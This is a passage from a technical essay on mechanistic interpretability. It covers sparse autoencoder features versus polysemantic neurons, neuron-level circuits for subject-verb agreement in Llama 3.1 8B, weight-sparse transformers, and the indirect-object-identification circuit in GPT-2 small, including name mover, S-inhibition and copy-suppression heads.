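The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, which penalizes every active feature. The columns of $W_d$ must have length one, because otherwise training could evade the penalty by shrinking $f$ and enlarging $W_d$.

A two-neuron case shows why this penalty can favor features that aren't neurons. Suppose some property of the text always sets the two neurons' activations to (2, 1). If an SAE has one feature per neuron, the penalty is 2 + 1 = 3. If it has a feature pointing along (2, 1), the penalty is only the length of that vector, $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. If the pattern is common, giving it a feature lowers the loss. The loss doesn't depend on whether a feature means anything to a person or affects the model's predictions, so researchers can check both separately.

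Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features, and mostly studied one with 4,096. One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Turning the feature off makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The same information is hard to see in individual neurons. The feature's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons. The neuron whose activity tracks the feature best is the mixed-language one, and Arabic is only a small fraction of what activates it.

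To compare typical features with typical neurons, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He gave each a score of up to 14, based on how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the effect on the output. The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, because looking only at the strongest activations can hide a neuron's other features, as it did in the toy networks. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis.

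Features also scored higher than neurons in an automated test, but by a smaller margin. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit, then used it to predict which tokens the unit makes more likely. Its predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

This is good evidence that most neurons in this model have no simple description, though it comes from a single rater who was also an author. A score of 0 also doesn't show how many roles a neuron has. The comparison partly favored the features, because Bricken and colleagues excluded the 460 of 4,096 features that never or almost never fired. The features also don't capture everything the neurons do. Replacing the neuron activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction, and the largest SAE preserved 94.5%.

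### What a polysemantic neuron does to a circuit diagram

Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on Korean text and 2 on citations. It always writes in the same direction, so that direction has to be a mixture, say $k + c$, to be useful in both cases. Later components use $k$ to predict Korean tokens and $c$ to predict what follows a citation.

Suppose a neuron is used for both Korean text and citations. A researcher tracing the circuit for completing Korean sentences finds that the neuron is active and that removing it makes the completions worse, and so labels it "Korean". On Korean text the neuron writes $3k + 3c$, where $k$ is the direction used for Korean and $c$ is the direction used for citations. The circuit diagram may therefore also contain an arrow from the neuron to a later component that reads along $c$. This connection is real, but it has no purpose in Korean sentences and exists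 only because the neuron uses the same output weights for citations.

The label is misleading when the input is an English bibliography. The neuron now writes $2k + 2c$, so a reader of the diagram would expect the model to start predicting Korean. If the model doesn't, some other neuron must be cancelling the $2k$, perhaps one that fires only on citations and writes $-k$. This second neuron doesn't fire on any Korean prompt, so it never appeared in the diagram.

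One response is to use SAE features instead of neurons as the nodes of the circuit diagram, but a feature can depend on many neurons. Neel Nanda repeated the 2023 work on a different one-layer model, in a comment that Bricken and colleagues published with their results. He found that a single neuron explained 4% of the features well, another 4% needed two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92% were spread densely over the layer. In *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that each of these neurons applies its own nonlinear function, so a circuit that passes through an MLP either becomes too large to handle or fails to separate what the layer does in general from what it does on one input. Their transcoders avoid this by imitating the MLP layer, from input to output, with a wider layer in which few units are active at once.

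By this point many researchers had concluded that neurons were the wrong units for circuits.

### Circuits traced in raw neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) challenges this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE features on a standard benchmark of subject-verb agreement. Each example is a pair of unfinished sentences that differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which calls for "have", and "The secretary near the cars", which calls for "has". For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it. The main model was Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B.

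They measured behaviour by the logit difference $m$, the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the other form. To test a circuit $C$, they kept its nodes and set every other node of the same kind to its average activation. They then computed

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every such node set to its average. If the full model has a logit difference of 4, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. It should be close to 0, since a model that still gets the verb right without the circuit must contain another mechanism that the circuit leaves out.

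To decide which neurons belong in the circuit, they gave each one an attribution score:

$$\text{score}(v) = \left(v(x) - v(x')\right) \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

The first factor is how much the neuron's activation differs between the two sentences of a pair. The second is the gradient, or how strongly a small change in the neuron would affect the logit difference. The gradient is hard to estimate in a deep network because each nonlinear step distorts it. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages it over a series of points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which holds the attention weights, the normalization factors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function fixed at their values for the current input, so that one backward pass is enough. They used this simplified model only to choose neurons and tested the circuits on the original model.

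With this method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and around 100 were enough to control the model's choice of verb. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 in total. The circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features from the same layers. Two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 gave similar results.

Part of the disagreement with earlier work comes from the definition of a neuron. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which sums the contributions of all the layer's neurons. That output goes into the residual stream, where no single coordinate has a special role. Using each neuron's activation before this sum made circuits about 100 times smaller. The better attribution method closed the rest of the gap between neurons and SAEs.

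This result is strong for the number of nodes, but less so for the number of connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed around 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In a second experiment, the chat version of Llama answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 important neurons for this prompt. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations usually changed the answer in the way they would expect from its label. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals. These labelled groups have good causal support, but they contain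 only 9% of the neurons in the circuit.

Circuits made of learned features also need this kind of causal check. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used SAEs to study subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. They found a chain of features they describe as "plural noun", "plural matrix subject" (the subject of the main clause) and "generate a plural verb". Removing these features made the model produce singular verbs. The corresponding singular features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. Some features that were active on plural nouns did not influence the verb, so a feature can clearly respond to plurals without being part of the circuit.

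### A role in one behaviour and a role overall

The appendix to Arora and colleagues' paper contains evidence against the claim that neurons are mostly monosemantic, and their result doesn't show that the claim is true.

On other text, one of the most important neurons in the agreement circuit, neuron 4140 in layer 17, fires on plural nouns in several languages, which is close to what its place in the circuit suggests. Others are harder to describe. Neuron 11158 in layer 30 has large positive activations on the English word "it" and large negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Neuron 13476 in the same layer is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural forms in other languages, including German verbs and a Ukrainian noun. Activations in Llama can have either sign because each is the product of two quantities, and a negative activation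 writes the opposite direction to a positive one. This resembles the toy network that stored two features at opposite ends of one dimension.

The addition experiment more directly compares a neuron's role in a task with its general description. Arora and colleagues ran the chat model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons that mattered only for certain answers. The score in the table is the probability that the neuron gets a higher attribution on a random problem with the stated kind of answer than on a random problem without it, so 0.5 means no relation. The descriptions come from an earlier automated project, which had a language model propose explanations of when each neuron fires and kept the one that best predicted its activations.

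| Neuron | Role in addition | Score | General description (shortened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, 10677 | Sum ends in 1 | 0.999 | The word "and" before lists |
| Layer 28, 10436 | Sum ends in 7 | 0.990 | Years such as 2017 or 1797, with US presidents |
| Layer 24, 8034 | Tens digit is 6 | 0.882 | History, notably Lyndon B. Johnson |

No one would guess from these descriptions what the neurons do in addition problems. But the mismatches may have different causes. The neuron for 2017 and 1797 could respond to numbers that end in 7, in which case it has one role and the description is too narrow. Johnson was president in the 1960s, so the third neuron may be related to the digit 6 in dates as well as in sums. There is no obvious link between "and" in lists and sums ending in 1, so the neuron associated with both may be polysemantic, or its automatic description may be poor. We can't tell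 which from the addition circuit.

The attribution scores for the agreement circuit, like activation patching, reflect only what differs between the two sentences of a pair, which is almost only grammatical number. A neuron with ten unrelated uses can therefore appear to have just one. Arora and colleagues also found small circuits when they scored neurons on single sentences, so matched pairs don't fully explain why the circuits are small. But those sentences came from the same four templates.

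Small circuits are compatible with polysemantic neurons, because a circuit can be a tiny part of the model and still share its neurons with other circuits. Suppose Llama has 10,000 behaviours, each with a circuit of 200 neurons. The circuit sizes would add up to 2 million, but the model has only 459,000 neurons, so the average neuron would belong to more than four circuits. Some of this overlap wouldn't require polysemanticity, since a neuron for plural nouns could do the same job in many circuits, so the count doesn't show that neurons are polysemantic.

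At the extreme, Arora and colleagues found 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons are always active, and the researchers removed them by hand because the neurons didn't seem to carry information about any particular task. Removing them makes the diagram easier to read, but it also discards neurons that the attribution method had marked as important to the behaviour. They might all do one routine thing, such as supplying a constant that later layers rely on, and no circuit for a single task would show this.

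*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a short exploratory study of Gemma 2 2B, found that most neurons looked polysemantic or uninterpretable when their activations were inspected on a single prompt. Among the neurons that most influenced a chosen output, clearer patterns, such as tracking one entity or preparing to give an answer, often appeared across several closely matched prompts. Copying one neuron's activation change from a prompt about San Francisco into one about Dallas raised the logit of "Sacramento" by 5.7. The study took about 20 hours and used few prompts, so it is weak evidence of how common such neurons are. Matched prompts seem to make neurons interpretable partly by hiding their other functions.

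Other work from 2026 suggests that neurons deserve more attention, though it doesn't show that they are monosemantic. *NeuronScope*, by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), assumes that polysemantic neurons are widespread. It groups the text that activates a neuron by meaning before explaining the neuron, and its explanations predict activations significantly better than those from single-pass methods. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many of the features learned by transcoders are "neurons in disguise", though it also documents features that don't match any single neuron. If many features are neurons, learned features may look better than neurons partly because they are a selection of the cleaner ones. Arora and colleagues add that SAE features can be polysemantic too, and that SAEs leave an unexplained error in every reconstruction.

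### Training for simpler parts

Researchers can also try to train a model whose neurons have fewer roles, instead of looking for better units in a finished model. Bricken and colleagues tried this by making very few neurons active at a time, in the extreme case only one. Superposition is impossible in that case because no combination of neurons can represent anything, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

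They explain this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The text has one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three tokens. Its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, so ordinary language-model training favors it.

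In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and limited their connections by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons or to combine many concepts in one.

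Researchers tested sparse models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it with every other node fixed at its average activation over the pretraining data. Each node was one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well.

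The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and a second neuron is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. The first neuron's signal controls where head 10.82 attends, and the head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Removing these nodes from the full model badly damages performance, so they are necessary as well as sufficient.

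The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network. This circuit uses 9 of them, and the other 32 presumably serve other purposes. When Gao and colleagues examined the nodes across the whole pretraining dataset, some were exactly monosemantic and others weren't. The mixing was worse for harder tasks, with concepts "smeared across a number of nodes which also perform other tasks", though to a much lesser extent than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition across small groups of nodes might be useful, or that much wider models might eliminate it.

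At a given size, making a model's weights sparser makes its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both its predictions and its circuits, but a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier.

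The small circuits may also not describe what the full models do. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller. But some nodes changed roles when the rest of the model was removed. In a circuit for choosing between "him" and "her", one node responded to the gender of the first name in the sentence and raised or lowered the logit of "him" accordingly. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of the sentence didn't depend on that name. The circuit search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the correct word is "is" for male names and "when" for female names, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. Drori set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages but may have made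 the circuits less faithful to the full model.

A commenter on Drori's post suspects, without having checked, that circuits of raw neurons have the same weakness. Given enough nodes to remove, a search can find combinations whose effects cancel, so the model still gives the right answer. Arora and colleagues rank neurons by their scores in the intact model instead of searching for the subset that performs best, so their circuits should be less vulnerable.

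Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, come closest to testing for a single role on the full distribution, although they do it for individual weights in MLP layers and not for whole neurons. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a sample of training-like text the predictions changed. A language model then wrote short programs that tried to describe those places, such as "a word right after a quotation mark". To pass, a description had to meet three conditions on text that the language model hadn't seen:

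- Restoring the weight only where the description applies repairs at least 75% of the damage.
- Restoring it everywhere else repairs at most 25%.
- The description applies to no more than half of all positions, which rules out "everywhere".

In the model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights had a description that reliably passed. The share was 9.6% in a sparse model from Drori, 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture, and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. A weight can fail because the language model didn't generate the right description, so the true shares may be higher. The difference between sparse and dense models is more informative, and it held when the researchers compared only weights of similar importance. Even among the most important weights in the sparse models, only about a quarter had a description that passed.

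## Name mover heads in GPT-2 small

Several of the best-known role labels for attention heads come from a study of one task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI). Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, and John is the subject.

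The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects, and either name could come first. Success was again measured by a logit difference, here between the indirect object's name and the subject's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, since such sentences can also continue with words that aren't names.

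### A three-step algorithm and 26 heads

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model carries out a simple algorithm:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They assigned 26 heads to seven classes, which together implement these steps.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
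|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, on the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, and also signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers away from "John" |
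| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the end to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend from the end to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Raise the logit of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

To find these heads, they worked backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. It replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt, but only along the direct route to a chosen later component, while all other heads stay fixed. The replacement prompts had the same grammar but used three different names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", so no name was repeated and there was no clear answer. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 along the direct route to the logits caused a large drop in the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and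 11.10 caused a large increase.

The first three heads are called "name movers" because of where they attend and what they write. At the end of the sentence, they put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. The more they attended to a name, the more they wrote in the direction that raises its logit (correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues also computed what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. In more than 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens whose logits the head raised most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

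This is good evidence that the three heads copy names, but a head that copied every kind of token would pass the same tests. Wang and colleagues also ran the model on repeated sequences of random tokens and found that most of the name movers and backup name movers raise the logit of the correct next token. The word "name" in the label therefore seems to come from the choice of task.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

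To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues kept its heads' outputs at the token positions where they have their roles and replaced all other head outputs with averages over the three-name prompts. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. They left the MLP layers running, so the circuit doesn't explain what these layers contribute. The model can't do the task without them, however, and removing every MLP layer after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

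A high score on this test is weak evidence that the list of heads is right. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. Write $F$ for the average logit difference, $M$ for the model, $C$ for the circuit and $K$ for some set of heads in the circuit. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing $K$ should hurt both equally, and this gap should be small:

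$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|$$

A large gap for some $K$ means the model has another way to do the task that the circuit leaves out. The gaps were small when Wang and colleagues chose $K$ at random or removed one class at a time. When they searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference. One such set contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The researchers couldn't say what the circuit was missing because these sets mixed heads from several classes.

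Variengien, who co-wrote the paper, later tried a stricter method called causal scrubbing, which replaces everything a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with values from other prompts. The logit difference fell to 50% of its original value when all the MLP layers could still pass information along the circuit's paths, and to 22% when only direct connections between its heads remained. Variengien's best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths also matter and have no short description.

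The label "backup name mover" covers heads that behave differently from one another. Wang and colleagues found the class by removing all three name movers, which lowered the logit difference by only 5%. They then selected the eight heads outside the other classes that had the largest effect on the output after the removal, so the class is defined by that effect and not by what the heads do when the model runs normally. Four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, head 11.2 prefers to copy "John", and head 9.7 attends to the second "John".

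### The signal that tells the name movers where to look

The S-inhibition heads attend from the end of the sentence mainly to the second "John". Wang and colleagues found that these heads pass on a token signal, which identifies the name to avoid, and a position signal, which identifies the place to avoid regardless of the name there.

To separate the two, they replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered sentences. Using different names removes the token signal, and swapping the order of "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause reverses the position signal. The logit differences were as follows:

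| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum approximates these results:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}}$$

Each $s$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the name signal, and reversing the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John".

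A few heads can carry enough information to decide the answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of sets of heads with those from a second prompt and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. In GPT-2 small, no pair of its 144 heads was enough, but a set of three was. In each of five other models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in random seed, exactly one pair was enough. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate, so the number of heads that share this function can vary between models that do the task about equally well.

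Wang and colleagues traced the position signal back to the induction and duplicate token heads, but they didn't work out what it was. They expected it to encode the distance between the two mentions of "John". As support, they reported that adding text at the start of the sentence, which moves both mentions by the same amount, left the logit difference unchanged.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on the combined output of each layer's heads and removed the learned features of layer 5 one at a time. The three features that noticeably affected the logit difference were all active on repeated tokens whose earlier occurrence was next to the word "and". This suggested that the signal encodes whether the repeated name came before or after "and" in the opening clause.

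They tested this without the SAEs. At the second "John", they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6, where the induction heads are, with outputs from altered sentences. They measured how much of the logit difference remained, on a scale from 0% (these outputs set to zero) to 100% (these outputs unchanged).

- In one experiment they changed both names, added text at the start of the sentence and added more text between the two mentions of the subject, but kept the subject on the same side of "and". This preserved 93%.
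- In the other they changed only the word "and", to "alongside". This preserved 43%.

The 93% result is strong evidence against the distance explanation, because the effect almost entirely survived when the distance changed. The 43% result shows that the word "and" matters, but it leaves a sizeable part of the signal unexplained. The model may treat "alongside" as a weaker version of "and", or these layers may also carry more general information about the order of the names. Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole layers, so their experiment doesn't show how much each induction head contributes.

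Wang and colleagues could hardly have found this with their sentences, because all 15 templates join the two names with "and". As a result, the order of the names, the distance between the mentions and the relation to "and" always changed together.

The "and" signal also makes the role of the induction heads less surprising, because ordinary induction could produce it. At the second "John", an induction head would attend to the token after the first "John" and copy it. That token is "and" if the sentence began "When John and Mary went", and "went" if it began "When Mary and John went", so it shows which side of "and" the name was on. Wang and colleagues thought that these heads had a different function here from the one they were named for, because later heads use their output as a pointer and not as a prediction of the next token. If ordinary induction produces the signal, the heads perform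 their usual operation, and only the S-inhibition heads' use of the result is new. Nobody has confirmed this explanation for the individual heads.

### Sentences in which both names are repeated

The algorithm's second step removes every repeated name, so the algorithm fails if the sentence also repeats "Mary". One example adds "Mary was happy" after the opening clause of the original sentence. Step 2 then leaves no name, but GPT-2 small still answers "Mary" with about 89% confidence.

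Wang and colleagues had used sentences like this to attack the model. Adding "Mary had a good day" lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23 and raised the share of cases where the model rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding the same sentence about John had no such effect, so the extra length wasn't the cause. They presented this as a successful use of the circuit, since they had used the algorithm to predict which sentences would cause trouble. But the algorithm can't distinguish between the names once both are repeated, and the model still rated the correct name as more likely in over three quarters of cases.

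Repeating the indirect object's name less prominently, as part of a place name, barely reduces performance. In 128 matched pairs of prompts, one version repeated the name this way, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to", and the other used a neutral word, as in "Cedar Park". The repetition lowered the logit difference by 0.23 on average and accuracy from 95.4% to 94.5%.

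Attention patterns suggest why. The duplicate token heads responded to the "Mary" in "Mary Park" about as strongly as they do to a repeated subject, putting more than half of their attention on the first "Mary". But the S-inhibition heads kept most of their attention on the second "John", so little of the signal about "Mary" would have reached the name movers. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, where the extra "Mary" is the subject of its own sentence, the S-inhibition heads attended to both that "Mary" and the second "John", which fits the larger drop.

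The heads' labels therefore hold up better in these tests than the algorithm does. The duplicate token heads still detect duplicates, but the model doesn't remove every duplicate they detect. A more accurate second step would be "avoid whichever repeated name the S-inhibition heads attend to". Turning this into an algorithm would require explaining what determines where these heads attend, which Wang and colleagues say they don't understand.

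### Head 10.7 and copy suppression

Head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, which makes the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues called it a negative name mover because it does the opposite of a name mover. When they simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the five most suppressed tokens in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. They speculated that such heads hedge the model's predictions, because the training loss is very high for confident wrong predictions.

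*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2024) studis the same head on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and finds that its main role is not specific to names. The paper's example is the prompt "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. Earlier parts of the model raise the logit of "love", because it has already appeared in the text.
2. At "and", head 10.7 forms its query from a residual stream that now contains the prediction "love". The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
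3. Its OV circuit writes against the direction that predicts "love", which lowers that logit.

Suppose the logits are 5 for "love" and 4 for "war", the right answer, and all other words are negligible. The probability of "war" is 27%. If the head subtracts 2 from the logit for "love", that probability rises to 73%. Now suppose the logits are 5 for "Mary", the right answer, and 1 for "John", as in an IOI sentence. Subtracting 2 from the logit for "Mary" lowers the probability of the right answer from 98% to 88%. The head performs the same operation in both cases, but it improves the prediction only when the copied word is wrong.

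McDougall and colleagues found both halves of this mechanism in the weights. For the QK circuit, they used the direction that predicts each vocabulary token as the query and compared it with the keys of all the tokens. The best match was the same token in 95.72% of cases. GPT-2 small uses one matrix to both embed and predict tokens, so the head might simply have been matching each token with itself. To test this, they repeated the comparison with queries made from each token's embedding (after the first MLP layer) instead of its prediction direction, and the matches were much worse. For the OV circuit, they found that 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary are among the ten most suppressed when the head attends to them.

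The weights only show what the head would do with idealised inputs. In real text, 78.24% of the tokens that received more than 10% of the head's attention were among the ten it suppressed most. McDougall and colleagues also sampled from the 5% of positions where the head had its greatest effect, which account for half of its benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, the model was already predicting a word from earlier in the text, and the head attended to that word and suppressed it.

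### How much of the head this explains

To measure how much copy suppression explains across OpenWebText, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They applied two restrictions:

- From each earlier token, the head could write only along the direction for that token, and only to lower its logit.
- It could use only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at the current position. An average replaced its output from all the others.

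They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{restricted}}$ is the average divergence when the head can only suppress copies, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the average divergence when an average replaces the head's whole direct effect on the logits. The result was 76.9% with both restrictions, 81.1% with only the restriction on writing, and 95.2% with only the restriction on earlier tokens. In the 1% of positions where removing the head changed the predictions most, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the head's effect.

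The measure covers only the head's direct effect on the logits, but that is most of what the head does. Removing the direct effect raised the model's loss by 0.0102, while removing the head's effects through later components raised it by 0.0016.

Few descriptions of a language model component have been tested this thoroughly on ordinary text, which makes head 10.7 the best case for a single role among the heads of the IOI circuit. The first version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) stated the claim more strongly. It was subtitled "Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" and described a head with "one main role across the entire training distribution". The 2024 version presents copy suppression as a motif that several heads share, and gives the same 76.9% for head 10.7.

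Head 10.7 had the highest score, 76.9%, but part of any head's score comes from how little the restrictions remove. The same restrictions preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, and most of those heads are not copy suppressors.

The restrictions also kept the head's own attention weights for the tokens it could still use, so the test didn't require copy suppression to predict how strongly the head attends to each one. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only how strongly the model predicted each earlier token, the share explained fell to 25%, even though they no longer restricted what the head writes. They raised it to 61% by also counting predictions of related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary. They acknowledge that they can't say precisely when, or how strongly, the head suppresses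 copies.

They concluded from this experiment that the head "has other important functions", but most of the experiment's failures looked like copy suppression that the calculation had missed. In 57 of 6,000 cases, the recalculated attention gave predictions very different from the model's. In 39 of those 57, the head attended most to a capitalised word, a far higher proportion than in ordinary text. This is indirect evidence for a single role, since it shows what the head attended to but not what it did there.

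How much of the head's effect copy suppression explains also depends on the measure. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's average effect on the loss, but only 45% of the size of its effect at individual positions. The head makes the correct token less likely almost as often as it makes it more likely, so helpful and harmful effects can cancel in the average. The 45% figure includes many small changes, and copy suppression explains more where the head's effect is largest.

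Some of the remaining behavior requires a broader description. In 42% of the cases McDougall and colleagues examined, the token that the head attended to was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons", or "wrapping" when it attended to "Wrap". They suggest that the head suppresses families of related words. It also mostly fails to suppress function words such as "of" and "the". The head still has one role, but an accurate description of it would be longer than "copy suppression", something like "suppresses words from earlier in the text that the model is about to repeat, along with their close relatives, but not function words".

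Kissane and colleagues found some independent evidence that head 10.7 suppresses copying. Their SAE for layer 10 contained features that suppress a token from earlier in the text, and head 10.7 contributed most to them. This evidence can't rule out that the head has other roles.

### What the negative and backup heads do before an ablation

Copy suppression also explains part of why removing the name movers does so little damage. Normally the name movers raise the logit of "Mary", and the negative heads respond by lowering it. Without the name movers, there is less of a prediction to suppress, so the negative heads lower the logit less, which offsets part of the loss. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to negative heads 10.7 and 11.10. When they replaced only the input that these heads receive from the name movers, the heads no longer attended much more to "Mary" than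 to "John".

The backup heads attend to "Mary" less when the name movers copy it. Ablating the name movers makes the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and raise its logit. This suggests that the backup heads always respond to the name movers, and that the ablation only makes the response visible.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this idea directly. Instead of only removing a component's signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from normal (1) through absent (0) to reversed (−1), and measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the right answer. If a backup switched on only when the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. They found that many components follow a straight line instead:

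$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.2 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.5, the component contributes −0.3 when the signal is normal and 0.2 when it is absent. The component follows the same linear rule in both cases, though comparing only these two points could suggest that a dormant backup had become active. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative $\gamma_r$ a counterweight. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten later heads that their intervention could reach followed a linear rule of this kind, and all seven were counterweights.

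The label "backup" is misleading for those heads because it suggests that their role is to take over when the name movers fail. In a trained model, the name movers almost never fail outside an experiment. On ordinary IOI sentences, the heads' response to the name movers makes the right answer less likely.

### Was "negative name mover" wrong or too narrow?

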